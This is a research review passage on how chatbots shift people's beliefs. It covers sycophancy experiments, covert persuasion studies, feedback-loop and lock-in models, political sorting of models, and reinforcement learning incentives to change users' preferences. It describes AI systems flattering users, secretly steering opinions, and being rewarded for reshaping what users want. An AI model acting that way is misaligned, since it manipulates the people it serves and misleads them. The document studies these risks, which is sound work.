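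A much smaller experiment found effects that lasted. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four with a chatbot instructed to change their judgments and four with a control chatbot. The first chatbot shifted their judgments to be stricter or more lenient, as instructed, and the shifts were larger two weeks later than immediately afterward. The effects did not extend to punishment, and participants did not notice the attempt to persuade them. It is unusual for an effect to grow after the conversation, and the sample was small, so the result needs to be replicated.

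The control chats changed nothing, but *Deflecting the Value Compass* describes them as unrelated to the moral judgments. If so, they provide little evidence about ordinary conversations in which a chatbot helps someone think through a dilemma without trying to change their mind.

### Sycophancy

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. Preference training can encourage sycophancy, which means agreeing with users too much or flattering them. Such agreement pushes users further towards what they already think. For example, two sisters who describe the same quarrel to the same chatbot could each come away more certain that the other should apologise.

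Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One of their tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such agreement affects people. In the most realistic of their experiments, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had made one version of the chatbot about as sycophantic as commercial models at the time, and the other non-sycophantic. On seven-point scales, people who talked with the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right than those who talked with the other version. They were also 0.49 points less willing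 to apologise, take steps to improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

The effects were larger in two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined being in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. A warm, humanlike tone made no significant difference to participants' judgments, and neither did whether they believed a person or an AI system had written the reply. Labelling advice as AI-generated would therefore probably not protect people from this kind of influence.

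Flattery could have this effect just by leaving things out. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their perspective. Agreement can also raise confidence without adding knowledge. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested this by having 557 people try to discover a hidden rule. In the classic version of this puzzle, a person sees the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and guesses that the rule is "even numbers going up by two", when any rising numbers will do. If a helper offers only examples that fit the guess, such as 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24, the person grows more confident but gets no closer to the rule. Conlon and Schwardmann read the experiment as evidence that using AI may strengthen people's tendency to favour what they already believe.

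Everyone in the conflict experiments received a reply, so the size of the effect depends on what the sycophantic replies were compared with. In the imagined conflicts, the non-sycophantic replies agreed with the forum that the person was in the wrong. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. The experiments had no group that went without advice, so their results cannot be used to separate the effect of criticism from the effect of flattery.

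A longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), had 1,364 Americans discuss personal problems every other day for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with no chatbot. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one did not make people significantly more certain of their views or less intellectually humble. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

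People who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, though they spent about as much time with other people. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends or family. That could matter more than the effect of any one conversation, since friends and family are often the ones who would tell someone to apologise.

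Conlon and Schwardmann found results that conflict with the usual worry. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with another person. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked with a chatbot before making their final choice, and others decided without one.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann had surveyed 249 researchers in advance, and 82% expected people to move further apart. A more sycophantic chatbot weakened the convergence but did not leave people further apart than when they decided alone.

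Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people allow for the flattery and still learn from the facts and arguments. A user who expects a chatbot to be encouraging will not take mild encouragement as strong evidence. In line with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than less frequent users.

This explanation may apply less well to personal conflicts. A chatbot can add useful facts to an investment decision, but it has only the user's account of a quarrel. If its response leaves out the other person's perspective, the user learns little new from it, however well they discount the flattery.

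### Deliberate persuasion as a yardstick

Experiments in which chatbots try to persuade people produce much larger effects than most of those above. Velez and colleagues measured how much of that effect remains in everyday use. They built their own chatbot, with web search and a phone app, and recruited 3,160 registered voters who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

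Before the eight weeks began, the team also ran a separate test, paying participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either favoured it or gave a balanced view. The table shows how far each experience moved people towards the side the chatbot argued for.

| Experience | Shift (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks of secret persuasion, average for everyone in the group | 0.034 |
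| The same eight weeks, estimate for people whom the arguments reached | 0.068 |
| Paid task: discussing social media with a favourable chatbot | 0.168 |
| One openly persuasive conversation about basic income | 0.36 |

The open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of secret persuasion moved it by about one point, which was not statistically significant.

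The gap is partly because basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economics stories and suggested topics to make it more likely to come up. Being in the group raised a person's chance of encountering the arguments by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that figure (0.034 / 0.51) gives roughly the second row of the table, the effect on people who encountered the arguments.

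That estimate is less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity cannot be the whole explanation. A typical secret attempt included 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The timing of the surveys probably matters too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation straight afterwards, whereas a passing remark might have been weeks old by the final survey. The average effect was 0.099 among people who had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before that survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the week before it. Those figures compare people who chose to talk about different things at different times, so they are only suggestive.

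In a typical persuasion experiment, researchers pay people to discuss an assigned topic with a chatbot that argues throughout, then ask for their opinion immediately afterwards. This measures the effect of a persuasive conversation once one takes place, so multiplying the result by the number of chatbot users would greatly overstate everyday influence. The same caution applies to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which involved nearly 77,000 British voters and more than 700 political topics, according to The Spokesman-Review. Velez and colleagues quote the study's warning that it is unclear how far people would keep up such demanding discussions outside a survey.

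Everyday influence could also be larger than the secret-persuasion result suggests. That result concerns one policy, which the chatbot could mention at most once in a relevant conversation. An unplanned lean can affect the answer whenever a user raises a contested subject, across many subjects.

### When influence improves beliefs

Conversations with chatbots can make people's beliefs more accurate. The best-known examples are attempts to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which AI dialogues reduced such beliefs by 0.45 standard deviations on average. In their own study, an open conversation shifted views on basic income by somewhat less. Potter and colleagues describe a study by Costello and colleagues in which the reduction in conspiracy beliefs lasted more than two months. People who hold conspiracy theories have a reputation for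 ignoring evidence, so these results suggest that chatbots can do more than flatter people or exploit their weaknesses.

These chatbots had instructions to persuade, however, and the same technique can also spread false beliefs. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) summarizes the large British study as finding that chatbots were most persuasive when they packed their answers with information, but that greater persuasiveness could come with lower accuracy. A user who cannot check so many claims may find false ones just as convincing.

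Conlon and Schwardmann provide better evidence about ordinary advice, since their standard chatbot had no instructions to persuade. In decisions with a correct answer, the chatbot improved people's accuracy by a modest 0.12 standard deviations, despite its sycophancy. This means that a chatbot's influence is not harmful by default.

Most of the other experiments cannot show whether participants learned something or were misled. Some of the Trump supporters who moved towards Biden said that the chatbot had made valid points, but the researchers measured their voting preferences, not their knowledge of the policies. When people are deciding how much weight to give a career over a partner, there is no correct answer to check their views against.

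Users' own ratings are poor evidence that a chatbot is accurate or unbiased. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an AI voter guide, built on nonpartisan data, that people rated as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased in an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters. The guide may well deserve those ratings, but participants in Cheng and colleagues' study also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more than the non-sycophantic one and rated its answers higher in quality.

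## How small shifts can grow across a population

If a writing tool shifts the opinions of a million people by two points each on a 100-point scale, and they never discuss the subject, the average opinion moves by two points. But people read each other's posts, so part of a shift can pass from one person to another and eventually return to the person it came from. It can also return through the AI system, because developers train new models on what users write and which answers they prefer.

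Nobody has followed either loop from start to finish in a real society. Researchers have built mathematical models of what would happen if people and AI systems behaved in certain ways, and have tested some of the steps in experiments.

### Opinions that pass through an AI system

Tsirtsis and colleagues, who found in an experiment that language models slant the posts they edit, also modelled how that slant would affect a whole social network. They adapted a standard model of social influence that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 and later researchers checked against experiments with people.

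Everyone in the network has an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). In each round, people read their neighbours' posts and average them with the opinion they held at the very start, which they never entirely abandon. An AI system edits the posts before anyone reads them. Each person's opinion changes by this rule:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ·xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ)·Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ·f(xⱼ(t))

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and xᵢ(0) is the same person's initial opinion. The number λᵢ measures stubbornness. At 0.3, the initial opinion makes up 30% of the new one. Wᵢⱼ is the weight person i gives to neighbour j, and the weights for all the neighbours (the sum Σⱼ runs over them) add up to 1. The function f describes what the AI does to an opinion on its way to the reader. In the simplest version, it moves every opinion part of the way towards one fixed point:

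f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν

The Greek letter ν (nu) is the AI's neutral point, the only opinion it passes on unchanged. Despite the name, this can be a strong opinion, and an AI with a neutral point of 0.9 would make lukewarm posts enthusiastic. The share of the original opinion that remains after editing is m. At m = 1 the AI changes nothing, and when m is near 0 every post ends up expressing an opinion close to ν.

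Suppose that everyone has a stubbornness of 0.3, m is 0.8 and the AI's neutral point is 0.7. The population's average opinion of a proposal starts at 0.45, which is slightly against it. Editing everyone's posts once raises the average expressed opinion to 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.50. Editing experiments measure this kind of one-off bias, which here is 0.05. The table shows what happens when people keep reading and posting.

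| Round | Average opinion people hold | Average opinion they read, after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.485 | 0.528 |
| 2 | 0.505 | 0.544 |
| 3 | 0.516 | 0.552 |
| Long run | 0.530 | 0.564 |

In the first round, opinions rise by less than the one-off bias because people hold on to part of their initial view. But they then write more favourable posts, which the AI makes more favourable still. The average passes the midpoint in round 2 and settles about 0.08 above where it began. Tsirtsis and colleagues derived a formula for this long-run shift:

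long-run shift = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × one-off bias

In the example, the fraction is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 1.59, and multiplying it by 0.05 gives about 0.08. The formula holds if everyone is equally stubborn and each person's total influence on others equals others' total influence on them. Friends who influence each other equally would meet the second condition.

The AI gains this much influence because it also affects people indirectly, through their neighbours. In each round, a person's new opinion is 30% their own initial view, 56% their neighbours' opinions and 14% the AI's neutral point. But the neighbours' opinions are also mixtures of initial views and the neutral point. Once opinions settle, the population's average is about 68% initial opinion and 32% the AI's neutral point. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" that everybody has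 and whose opinion never changes.

The long-run shift exceeds the one-off bias only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which in this example means a stubbornness below about 0.44. If people had a stubbornness of 0.6, the average would stop at 0.48, short of the midpoint. Whether a bias is amplified therefore depends heavily on the subject. Someone who has held the same view of abortion for thirty years is probably far more stubborn about it than about whether schools should use AI.

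The shift in this model is also reversible, because people never forget their initial opinions. If everyone stopped using the AI, the average would drift back to 0.45. The average can shift by 0.08 without 8% of people changing sides, since many may only become a little less opposed. That would matter in a close referendum but hardly at all if most people were firmly opposed.

### Simulations on real networks

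Tsirtsis and colleagues then simulated the process on parts of the Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus networks. The Twitter network had about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower connections. They replaced the simple formula for f with curves fitted to edits that a Gemma model had made, and they let only some users adopt the AI. They ran each simulation for 100 rounds and repeated it 20 times.

In one set of simulations about abortion, 40% of users initially leaned in favour. Average opinion stayed opposed when nobody used the AI, and became more favourable as the share of AI users grew. The researchers also varied people's stubbornness and the initial balance of opinion, comparing a network in which 60% of users had the AI with one in which nobody did. Average opinion always moved in the direction the AI favoured, by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The largest shifts came when opinion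 was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

The figure of 8.9 is the top of a range. In the simple formula, amplification cannot exceed (1 − λ) / λ, so a factor of 8.9 would require a stubbornness of about 0.1, meaning that people would take 90% of their opinion from what they had just read. The formula is only a rough guide to the simulations, which use more complicated edits and networks, but they also produced larger shifts when people were less stubborn. A large amplification factor can still produce a small shift if the one-off bias is tiny.

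These simulations combine real connections and edits with made-up opinions and reactions. The researchers assigned initial opinions at random, whereas real friends tend to agree with each other. Simulated AI users have every post edited, and readers take the edited posts at face value. The model leaves out news events and ranked feeds. It could also underestimate the AI's influence, because it doesn't account for the possibility that accepting a tilted suggestion changes the user's own opinion.

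People also may not average opinions as smoothly as the model assumes. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalyses data from people who repeatedly reported a belief and received feedback from an AI system. They seemed to adjust weakly on average, but many reports did not change at all, and a smaller number changed a good deal. If chance determines who changes their belief in a given round, the average may still behave much as the model predicts. But if the same people never change, they keep pulling those around them toward their own fixed beliefs, which reduces the amplification.

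### When models learn from the people they influence

The AI in this model never changes, but real developers keep retraining theirs on data from users. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this retraining could make a population settle permanently on a false belief. For example, a user might tell a chatbot that a certain diet works, and the developer might train the next version on that conversation. The new version then describes the diet a little more favourably, and the user takes this as confirmation and speaks more confidently in the next conversation, although nobody has learned anything new about the diet.

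In their mathematical version, one AI and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone makes a new, imperfect measurement in each round. The users tell the AI their current estimates and how confident they are. The AI combines these with its own information and announces the result, which the users then combine with their own measurements. They wrongly treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it already includes their earlier estimates. The AI likewise treats the users' estimates as independent of its earlier announcements, so the group counts the same evidence repeatedly.

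How fast this builds up depends on the weight the AI gives each user's stated confidence (λ₁) and the weight each user gives the AI's (λ₂). A weight of 0 means ignoring the other side's confidence, and 1 means taking it at face value. These λs measure trust, so high values make lock-in more likely. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' model, λ instead measures stubbornness, so a high value protects people from the AI's influence.

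Suppose the AI announces one unit of confidence. Each of the N − 1 users adopts λ₂ units of it and reports them back, and the AI counts each report at λ₁. The original unit has then returned as (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. The threshold for lock-in is therefore:

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

Below the threshold, recycled confidence fades and new measurements eventually bring everyone's estimates to the true value. Above it, recycled confidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so evidence from the early rounds outweighs all later evidence. With N = 101 (one AI and 100 users), the threshold is reached when both λs are 0.1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Qiu and colleagues checked this with 15 numerical runs per setting. The estimates converged on the true value at a product of 0.9, and every run settled on a false value at 1.1.

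Qiu and colleagues warn against concluding that any chatbot with a billion users is far above the threshold, because people tend to trust each source less as the group gets larger. Whether lock-in occurs also depends heavily on how the AI combines opinions. If it adds up the confidence of 100 users, its own confidence becomes very high. If it only reports their average confidence, λ₁ is 1/100, the product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is simply λ₂, and lock-in requires users to give the AI's claims more than their face value. Whether real preference training is closer to adding or to averaging is an open question, and the threshold means little until it is answered.

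The proof also does not show how wrong the final belief would be. It shows that the group will not reach the exact truth, but a large group whose early errors are independent may get stuck very close to it. The result is more worrying if most people start with the same mistake. Qiu and colleagues also mention influences that their model omits, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human opinions.

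### Tests of the lock-in hypothesis

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models playing all the parts. They gave 100 simulated people opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four subjects, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority" that they believed to be an expert, but that only summarised what they had told it. On all four subjects, the group converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9.

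One of the simulated groups went from about 0.5 to about 0.9, a more extreme outcome than double counting alone would produce. In the mathematical model, the final estimate is a weighted average of early measurements, so a group that started balanced around 0.5 should end up near the middle. The language models may have caused the larger shift by favouring whichever view was slightly more popular, or by agreeing with an expert more readily than people would.

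*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) provides better evidence that double counting matters, although it too is a simulation. Its models received a series of reports that repeated earlier claims without adding evidence. Training the models to give these repeats less weight reduced drift and error by about 65% to 91%, depending on the model and the measure. A system that tracks where its information came from may therefore be able to weaken the feedback loop.

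Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over a year on a website offering access to OpenAI's models. They extracted the concepts that came up and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. They measured diversity by how far apart users' concepts were on this tree, concentrating on concepts about morality, politics or religion. If the loop exists, this diversity should decline over time, and the trend should turn downward when the site switches to a model trained on newer human data.

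The results were mixed:

| Test | Result for moral, political and religious concepts |
|---|---|
| Trend over time, GPT-4 users | Diversity fell |
| Trend over time, GPT-3.5 users | Diversity rose |
| Three switches to a new model version | The trend turned downward each time, but for one switch, four of the five alternative measures showed no significant downturn |
| Heaviest 1% of users, followed individually | Lower diversity after updates, just short of statistical significance |

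For the heaviest users, the researchers tried six combinations of measures and data. All six results pointed towards lower diversity, but only two were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they do not know why diversity fell after the updates. Other things may have changed at about the same time, and OpenAI may not have trained its models on these conversations. They measured a modest loss of variety in the moral questions people bring to a chatbot, which is much less serious than the outcome they fear, a belief that nobody can dislodge. People who ask fewer kinds of moral question may still disagree about the answers.

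### Users who choose models by politics

In both models, everyone uses the same AI. If conservatives and liberals use different ones, each group could instead drift towards its own AI's neutral point. The population's average might then barely change while the two groups move apart.

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a split could widen. Users pick a model that suits their politics, the developer trains it on their feedback, and the model moves further towards their views, which attracts more people like them. For this to happen, politics has to affect which model people choose, feedback has to make lasting changes to the model, and users have to notice and respond to those changes.

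There is good experimental evidence that politics affects which AI system people choose. In a companion experiment that Törnberg and colleagues draw on, 1,884 Americans compared the outputs of four AI systems and then chose one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. Overall, 71% of participants went back to a model they had preferred before.

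*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) found a similar pattern in a separate test with fact-checking chatbots. In that test, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning bot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Three-quarters of moderates also chose the left-leaning bot.

To test whether feedback could make identical models diverge, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of them on feedback from simulated users. One copy's users were 90% Democrats and the other's were 90% Republicans. They then asked both copies 160 survey questions that had not appeared in training and on which the parties disagree strongly. The two copies of a small Qwen model gave different answers to 41% of the questions, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS and 12% for Mistral. In all five runs for each type of model, the copy with the mostly Democratic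 users gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats.

Törnberg and colleagues describe the 90–10 audience split in this test as a stress test, not an estimate of the actual market. It is much more lopsided than the splits people seem to create by choosing for themselves. In the experiment with paid answers, the parties' choices differed by about 20 percentage points. With two models and two parties of equal size, that would give each model an audience split of roughly 60–40. Gentler training also greatly reduced disagreement between the copies, to 3% or 4% for Qwen and Mistral.

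Developers could prevent much of the divergence by pooling feedback. In a smaller test, two copies that learned only from their own audiences disagreed on 31.9% of the questions. When both learned from the general population, they disagreed on 3.8%, which probably reflects random differences in training. A company can easily pool feedback from its own users, but rival companies have little reason to share theirs.

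Törnberg and colleagues then combined these steps in a simulation with 5,000 users and four AI models that started out almost alike. The models moved apart, and each generally kept its initial place in the political order, so a small chance difference at the start could decide which one became the conservatives' AI. When the researchers shuffled the feedback so that models no longer learned from their own users, the divergence nearly disappeared. With settings based on their experiments, the models diverged in some simulations but not in others, depending mainly on how different they seemed to users.

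Nobody has yet tested whether users would notice the differences this kind of training creates and switch models because of them. Existing models may also be too similar to divide the public neatly. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) reports that the ordinary answers of every model tested except Grok were more popular with liberals than with conservatives, and that Grok's lean varied by issue. If most people use models with a similar lean, the result is closer to Tsirtsis and colleagues' shared neutral point than to two separate camps.

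### Assistants that learn one person's values

A single AI can also treat its users differently, in which case it does not pull them all towards the same point. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) describes a test in which six models answered survey questions. When the models had no information about who was asking, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the questions. When the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell to 14–43%.

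Personalised assistants could have a larger effect, because they remember their users for years. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (July 2026), models what might happen if everyone had one. In the model, each assistant builds up a picture of its user's values from past behaviour and acts on it, which pulls the user back towards their earlier values.

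Meanwhile, society keeps changing. Imagine a man whose assistant has learned that he puts work before family. His colleagues start taking long parental leaves, and he begins to wonder whether he should too, but the assistant goes on filling his calendar as before. If social conditions change at a steady speed, a user in this model trails behind them by a fixed distance:

lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / r)

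Here v is the speed at which conditions change, w is how quickly the person adapts to them, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, and r is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the user. Without an assistant, α is 0 and the lag is v / w. With the model's standard settings, α and r are both 0.1, so the assistant doubles the lag. If its pull were five times as strong, the lag would be six times as long as without an assistant.

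Users may not notice, because in this model they stop using an assistant only when it no longer matches their values. If the user's and the assistant's values are out of date in the same way, they still match, and the user keeps using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap", and sycophancy makes it harder to escape. They also consider the case where institutions adapt to what people currently value, in which the assistants slow change in society as a whole as well as in individuals.

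This kind of personalisation slows changes in people's values but doesn't drive people apart. If conditions stop changing, the assistant's picture of its user eventually becomes accurate and its pull on the user disappears. People's values then depend on their circumstances and on each other. If social influence is strong enough, distinct groups converge on a shared average with or without assistants. Tomašev and colleagues also tried giving every assistant some values chosen by its developer, which pulled the groups together, much as a shared neutral point would.

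Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Their formula suggests that the small ones would form less easily. With one user and one AI, N is 2 and the threshold becomes λ₁λ₂ = 1, so at least one side has to take the other's confidence at face value or give it even more weight. That condition is hard to meet with an occasional user, but perhaps not with someone who relies on a deferential assistant all day.

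Tomašev and colleagues suggest that when a user falls behind social change, an assistant should pull less toward the user's earlier values and update its picture of the user faster. That requires knowing which way the user's values ought to change. The researchers assume that social change is an improvement, which they acknowledge is a serious limitation. If a society were turning against the rights of a minority, an assistant that kept reminding people of their earlier values could do some good. The argument also rests on equations and simulations, with no data from people who use such assistants.

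### Who talks to whom

AI systems can also change who talks to whom, which Tsirtsis and colleagues' model keeps fixed. To study this, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, invited Americans to discuss divisive subjects, such as immigration, in online chat rooms of three or four people. Each session had four three-minute rounds, and after each round participants could stay, move to another room or open a new one.

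Some participants had no help. Others saw messages written by GPT-4o that they could send, edit or ignore. The researchers instructed one version of the AI to firmly reinforce the user's position. The other version, which they call relational, also received the positions of the other people in the room, with instructions to acknowledge their points and look for common ground.

Huq and colleagues measured segregation as the correlation between the opinions of people who shared a room. With the relational suggestions, segregation fell by an average of 0.135 on a scale from −1 to 1, a significantly better result than without help. The suggestions that reinforced people's own positions did not significantly change segregation, but they made the average opinions of different rooms move further apart than without help.

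Conversations seem to explain much of the difference. Without AI help, people wrote less positively the more they disagreed with others in the room, but with relational suggestions, disagreement hardly affected their tone. Rooms with many positive messages then tended to become more diverse. This happened even though about a quarter of participants with relational suggestions never sent one. Those who relied on the suggestions most also sent the most messages, so the AI's tone still spread.

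Asking people to be nice did not have the same effect. In a later experiment, participants saw a permanent reminder to acknowledge others' points and use a cooperative tone, but got no suggested messages. Their tone improved slightly, but segregation stayed about the same as without help.

These sessions lasted half an hour and involved strangers who could leave a room with one click, whereas leaving a family or a workplace is much harder. Only 6.4% of participants ever changed their stated position, so the AI mostly affected who people spent time with rather than what they thought.

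In Tsirtsis and colleagues' amplification formula, the shift in average opinion does not depend on who is connected to whom. As long as the formula's assumptions hold, average opinion shifts by the same amount in a divided network as in a well-mixed one. An AI that helps people with different views get along could therefore still move all of them in the same direction.

### What researchers have seen in real populations

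The clearest population-wide change so far is in language. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite work by Yakura and others that found people's own language patterns changed after language models became popular. This shows that habits can spread from AI systems to people on a large scale, but people who adopt a chatbot's vocabulary don't necessarily adopt the political views it expresses.

Experiments with groups of people have produced some of the other predicted effects on a small scale. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites experiments by Glickman and Sharot in which interaction with an AI system amplified small initial biases in people's judgement. Qiu and colleagues point out that such experiments used artificial tasks, such as sorting images into two categories. In another study, stories became less varied when groups of AI systems kept revising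 each other's work, while groups that included people preserved more variety. There is also preliminary evidence that opinions end up less polarised in networks that mix people and AI systems. Lower polarisation could be good news or an early sign that everyone is drifting towards the same view, and measuring polarisation alone cannot show which.

No study has measured a small shift growing as it spreads through a real social network, found a chatbot locking a population into a false belief, or shown that commercial models are diverging because of who uses them. The WildChat analysis is the only one of these tests to use everyday conversations on a large scale, and its results are ambiguous.

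AI companies could find out much more than outside researchers can. Qiu and colleagues suggest that companies run randomised experiments on their own chatbots. For instance, a company could release a retrained model in some regions several months before others and survey people in all of them, including people who never use the chatbot. If non-users' opinions also shifted in the regions that got the new model first, the effect would have spread from person to person.

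## How training on users' reactions can reward changing the users

An AI system trained on its users' reactions can raise its score by finding answers or posts that suit its users, or by changing them so that they react better to what it offers. Developers usually want only the first, but a click or a thumbs-up looks the same in the training data either way.

Training a system on a score that rewards changing people adds a reason to worry about steering, because the system may get better at changing people as it gets better at earning the score.

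### When preferences can change

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives a reward for each one, and gradually learns a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that earns a high total. Developers normally assume that a single fixed reward function describes what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* drops that assumption. In its model, a person can be in different "cognitive states", which include their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge an event. Each state has its own reward function:

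R_θ(s, a, s′)

Here s is the situation, a is the system's action, s′ is the situation that follows, and θ (theta) is the person's cognitive state. The action can change θ as well as s, so the same action in the same situation can earn a different reward once the person has changed.

The main example concerns Bob, whose recommender can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one earns −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that earns +100. If the recommender stops, Bob returns to his original preferences. Taking the reward for leaving the original Bob alone as 0, a recommender that shows him conspiracy theories at every one of H steps earns:

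−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

It breaks even at two steps. Over any longer period, the best policy is always to show Bob conspiracy theories.

This total uses whatever preferences Bob has at each step. The same policy gets very different totals if Bob's original or final preferences decide what every step was worth:

| Steps | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Final preferences |
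|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | +200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 | +300 |
| 10 | +800 | −1,000 | +1,000 |

Recommenders that use reinforcement learning come closest to the first of these methods, because each click comes from the person as they are at that moment. Over ten steps, such a recommender would count an outcome as a success even though the original Bob would have scored it at −1,000.

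The numbers alone don't establish that the change is bad. If the recommender showed Bob mathematics lessons that he hated at first but came to love, the numbers would be the same, and most people would be pleased for him.

Formally, a system has an influence incentive if every best-scoring policy changes the person's preferences compared with a system that does nothing. Over two steps, leaving Bob alone scores as well as converting him, so the recommender has no influence incentive. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 100 points less than converting him, so it has one.

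### Long and short horizons

The number of steps that training counts is called the horizon. The paper proves that a long enough horizon creates an influence incentive in a fairly broad class of cases, where the person has two possible sets of preferences and a particular action permanently switches them from the first to the second. Each step is rewarded according to the preferences the person has at the time. If the best average reward per step that the system can earn after the switch is higher than the best it can earn without ever changing the person, every best-scoring policy changes the person once the horizon is long enough.

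Training can reward changing a user because the loss is limited, while the gain keeps adding up. Suppose a news app gets five clicks a day from a reader who likes local news. Turning the reader into a fan of celebrity gossip would lose the app 200 clicks, because the reader would find gossip dull at first, but the reader would then click six times a day. The extra daily click would make up for the loss after 200 days. Training the app to maximise clicks over several years would therefore reward converting the reader, but training it to maximise clicks over a week would not.

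The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he recovers when the recommender leaves him alone, but much the same reasoning applies. The theorem also doesn't establish how long the horizon must be or whether a real system would ever find the best policy.

An obvious remedy is to count only immediate rewards. This rules out influence that takes many steps to achieve or is rewarded too late to count. But it also hides the long-term downsides of influence, as the paper's clickbait example shows. Clickbait gets more clicks at first, but readers become disillusioned with the recommendations and click less later.

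An example with invented numbers illustrates the paper's argument. A trusting reader gives the recommender a reward of 5 for an honest headline and 8 for clickbait, but a single clickbait headline destroys that trust. After that, the rewards fall to 1 for an honest headline and 2 for clickbait. A recommender that maximizes only the next reward always chooses clickbait, even after the reader has lost trust. Over four steps it receives 8 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 14, while honest headlines would have brought 20. In this example, the short horizon creates the harmful influence, and a longer one would discourage it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

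Shortening the horizon would protect Bob but harm the clickbait reader, and lengthening it would do the reverse. To choose a horizon, a developer would have to know in advance which kind of influence was more likely, and a single product could easily produce both.

### Ratings given afterwards

In standard preference training, people compare answers after reading them. This resembles scoring by the person's final state, the last column in Bob's table, which rewards converting him even if there is only one step. The converted Bob does the rating, so the original Bob's objection does not affect the score.

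An answer can affect a rater's judgment before they rate it, by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out something that would have made them doubt it. The usual argument for rating things afterwards is that people know more by then, which is true only if the answer informed them rather than misled them.

The resemblance is only partial. The paper also compares preference training to an objective with a horizon of one step, since training on single answers doesn't reward a model for making the same person easier to please next week. The raters are often paid annotators, and the model usually has no information about them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a model can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. When the feedback comes from users, the conversation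 may reveal what a particular person is susceptible to.

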